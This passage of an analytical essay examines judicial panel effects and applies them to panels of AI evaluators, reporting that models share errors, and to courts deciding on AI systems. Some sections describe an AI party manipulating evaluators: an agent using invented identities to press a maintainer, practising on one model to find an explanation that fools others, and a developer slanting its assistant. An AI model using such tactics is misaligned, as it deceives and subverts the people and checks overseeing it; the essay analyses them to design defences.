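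*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) extended this work to 4,958 published decisions on politically contested subjects, using the party of the president who appointed each judge as a measure of ideology. Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent, a difference of 13 points. The party of a judge's colleagues mattered about as much, since judges of either party were 14 points more likely to cast a liberal vote when they sat with two Democratic appointees than with two Republican ones. In environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, some of them from Revesz's data, a judge's own party made a difference of 18 points and her colleagues' party made a difference of 19.

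| Panel | Liberal rulings |
|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% |

Majority voting alone would create some of this spread, because it exaggerates small differences between individuals, as in Condorcet's theorem. Sunstein and colleagues therefore calculated how panels would rule if each judge voted independently at her party's average rate. In the areas of law where a panel's make-up affected its rulings, all-Democratic panels would have issued liberal rulings 23 percentage points more often than all-Republican ones. The actual gap was 35 points, so the judges must have influenced one another.

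In abortion and death-penalty cases, by contrast, a judge's own party predicted her vote but her colleagues' party did not. Sunstein and colleagues think judges' convictions on these subjects are too strong for other panel members to change. If so, panel members will influence each other most where they are unsure, and few judges are likely to have firm convictions yet about how the law should treat AI systems.

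In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) used much of the same data to ask whether women judges change how their male colleagues vote. They matched votes by men on mixed panels with votes by similar men in similar cases on all-male panels. In sex discrimination cases, men were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote for the plaintiff when a woman sat with them. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to vote for the plaintiff. The other 12 areas of law showed no consistent effect of either kind.

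### Persuasion, dissent and consensus

Judges may move toward their colleagues because those colleagues persuade them. Boyd et al. favour a version of this explanation, in which female judges have professional experience of sex discrimination that male judges find informative. That would explain why the effect is limited to one area of law. It is less clear why the effect does not extend to sexual harassment, where women's experience would presumably be informative too.

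A judge may also vote with her colleagues without changing her mind. A dissent takes time to write, rarely changes the result, and can annoy people she will work with for years. Sunstein and colleagues report an informal understanding on many courts that judges will not dissent unless they disagree strongly. This wish for consensus explains why one judge yields to two, but not why two male judges would move toward the view of a female colleague whose vote they do not need.

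This could be because the majority moderates its ruling to avoid a dissent, particularly one that might attract a higher court's attention. A judge in the minority can also act as a whistleblower when her colleagues are about to ignore settled law. Boyd and colleagues could only partly test these strategic explanations, because few panels in their data had two women and one man.

None of these studies shows whether panel effects make rulings more accurate, because most of the cases have no agreed right answer. Discussion helps when one member points to a page in the record that the others missed, since they can check it. But it also spreads mistakes that are hard to check, and it makes the members' votes less independent.

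### One captured member

The same effects can help a party that has won over only one member of a panel. In the earlier example, a party that deserved to lose had a 51 percent chance of winning before a panel of three if it controlled one judge's vote and that judge did not influence the other two. If that judge also made each colleague 13 percentage points more likely to vote for the party, about the size of the effect Boyd and colleagues found, the party's chance would rise to 68 percent.

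On a panel, a judge who sincerely believes a party's arguments may do more damage than one who has taken a bribe, because she can argue openly and answer her colleagues' doubts without hiding a motive. The ban on private contact does not stop her, since it allows judges to consult one another. The other members then hear the party's argument from someone they trust, and the opponent cannot reply.

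An uncaptured member has some influence too. If a party has captured two of three judges, the third can threaten to write a dissent explaining what the other two have ignored. But she may decide a dissent is not worth the trouble, especially if she cannot tell whether her colleagues are captured or simply disagree with her.

### Panels of AI models

Developers and researchers often use several AI models as evaluators and take a majority vote, partly to reduce the effect of any one model's self-preference. This tends to work less well than Condorcet's theorem suggests, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

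*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models.

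The panel's majority verdict was right 72 percent of the time, but would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The best single model nearly matched the panel, at 71.8 percent. In two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel, although an evaluator would need reference answers to know which model was best.

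Some of these errors may reflect honest disagreement, because people often disagreed about the sentences too. But on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only about 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8, assuming the people were interchangeable.

Using models from different developers did not solve the problem. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a pair with no publicly stated connection, one model from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time when both were wrong.

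The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

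Newer models are more accurate but seem to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known labels.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
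| Those three plus three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| All eleven models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

Adding five weaker models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. The most accurate panel was still the three leading models from different developers, though it was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the panel of all eleven models was the most accurate, at 71 percent.

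Wrong labels may exaggerate the correlation between very accurate models, because the models all appear to make the same mistake whenever a label is wrong. If 3 percent of labels were wrong and each model independently made real errors 5 percent of the time, the measured correlation would be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed their estimate for the open-weight models, but those models make so many real errors that a few wrong labels matter much less.

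### When the party is an AI system

Panels still work against an AI party that has to influence each member separately. In AISI's test, the agent with invented identities concentrated on one software maintainer. If the project had required three maintainers to approve the code, the agent would have had to press two more, either of whom might have raised the alarm.

Persuasion is different, because an AI system can talk to nine judges with little more effort than it takes to talk to one. A larger panel is therefore only slightly harder to influence, and its size helps mainly by making it more likely that someone will report the contact.

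A panel can reduce or increase the influence that an AI system gains through judges' everyday use of it, depending on how many judges use it. The table shows the chance that those judges will form a majority on a randomly drawn panel.

| Share of judges who use the system | Single judge is a user | Users are a majority of three | Users are a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 10% |
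| 80% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

If few judges use the AI system, a larger panel makes it less likely that those who do will control the result, but if most judges use it, a larger panel makes their control nearly certain. A court that responds to a popular AI system by adding judges could therefore make the problem worse.

An AI party facing a panel of AI evaluators could practise on one model until it found an explanation that fooled that model. Some of the others would probably accept the same explanation, because models from different developers share errors.

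### Whether different members restore independence

A court could give the members of a panel different AI assistants. In the earlier example, nine judges who shared one assistant were worth three independent judges. Suppose they use three assistants instead, with three judges using each. If the assistants' errors are independent, the panel is worth six independent judges. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, like those of the three leading models from different developers, it is worth only 3.8.

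But giving judges different tools protects much better against deliberate influence than against shared mistakes. Suppose a developer slants its assistant to always give the wrong answer in the developer's own case. If all nine judges use it as before, the majority is right 17 percent of the time. If only three use it and the other six use no assistant, the majority is right 71 percent of the time. The court gains this protection even if commercial assistants usually make the same mistakes, as long as the developer controls only one of them. It gains much less if the whole industry has a stake in the case.

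Giving panel members different information may also help. One member could read the full record while another starts from the summaries, so that an omission in the summaries does not mislead both. Members with different backgrounds can also bring knowledge that the others lack, which is how Boyd and colleagues interpret their result. But a difference in background helps insulate the panel only if it bears on how the party reaches the judges. For example, including members of both political parties gives a panel little protection from a chatbot that all of them use every day.

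A court could reserve one seat for a judge who does not use the party's system. She might notice an assumption shared by the judges who do, but she would have only one vote, and judges who are alone on a panel often go along with their colleagues. In the cases where political party mattered, Sunstein and colleagues found that Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 63 percent of the time when sitting with two Democratic appointees and 45 percent when sitting with two Republican appointees.

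Each panel member could write down a provisional vote and her reasons before any discussion. This would preserve whatever independence the panel had and still let members correct one another afterwards. It would also show who changed her mind and whether one member had swayed the others. But members would have to work alone until the discussion, and a judge who has committed herself in writing may become harder to persuade, even with a good argument.

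A court could also require a unanimous vote to clear an AI system. If the same pressure on all three judges gives each a 55 percent chance of wrongly voting to clear a system, and they otherwise vote independently, a majority will clear it 57 percent of the time, but all three will do so only 17 percent of the time. But a harmless system that each judge would clear 70 percent of the time would pass only 34 percent of the time under a unanimity rule, compared with 78 percent under a majority rule. Requiring unanimity makes sense only where releasing a dangerous system would be much worse than delaying a safe one.
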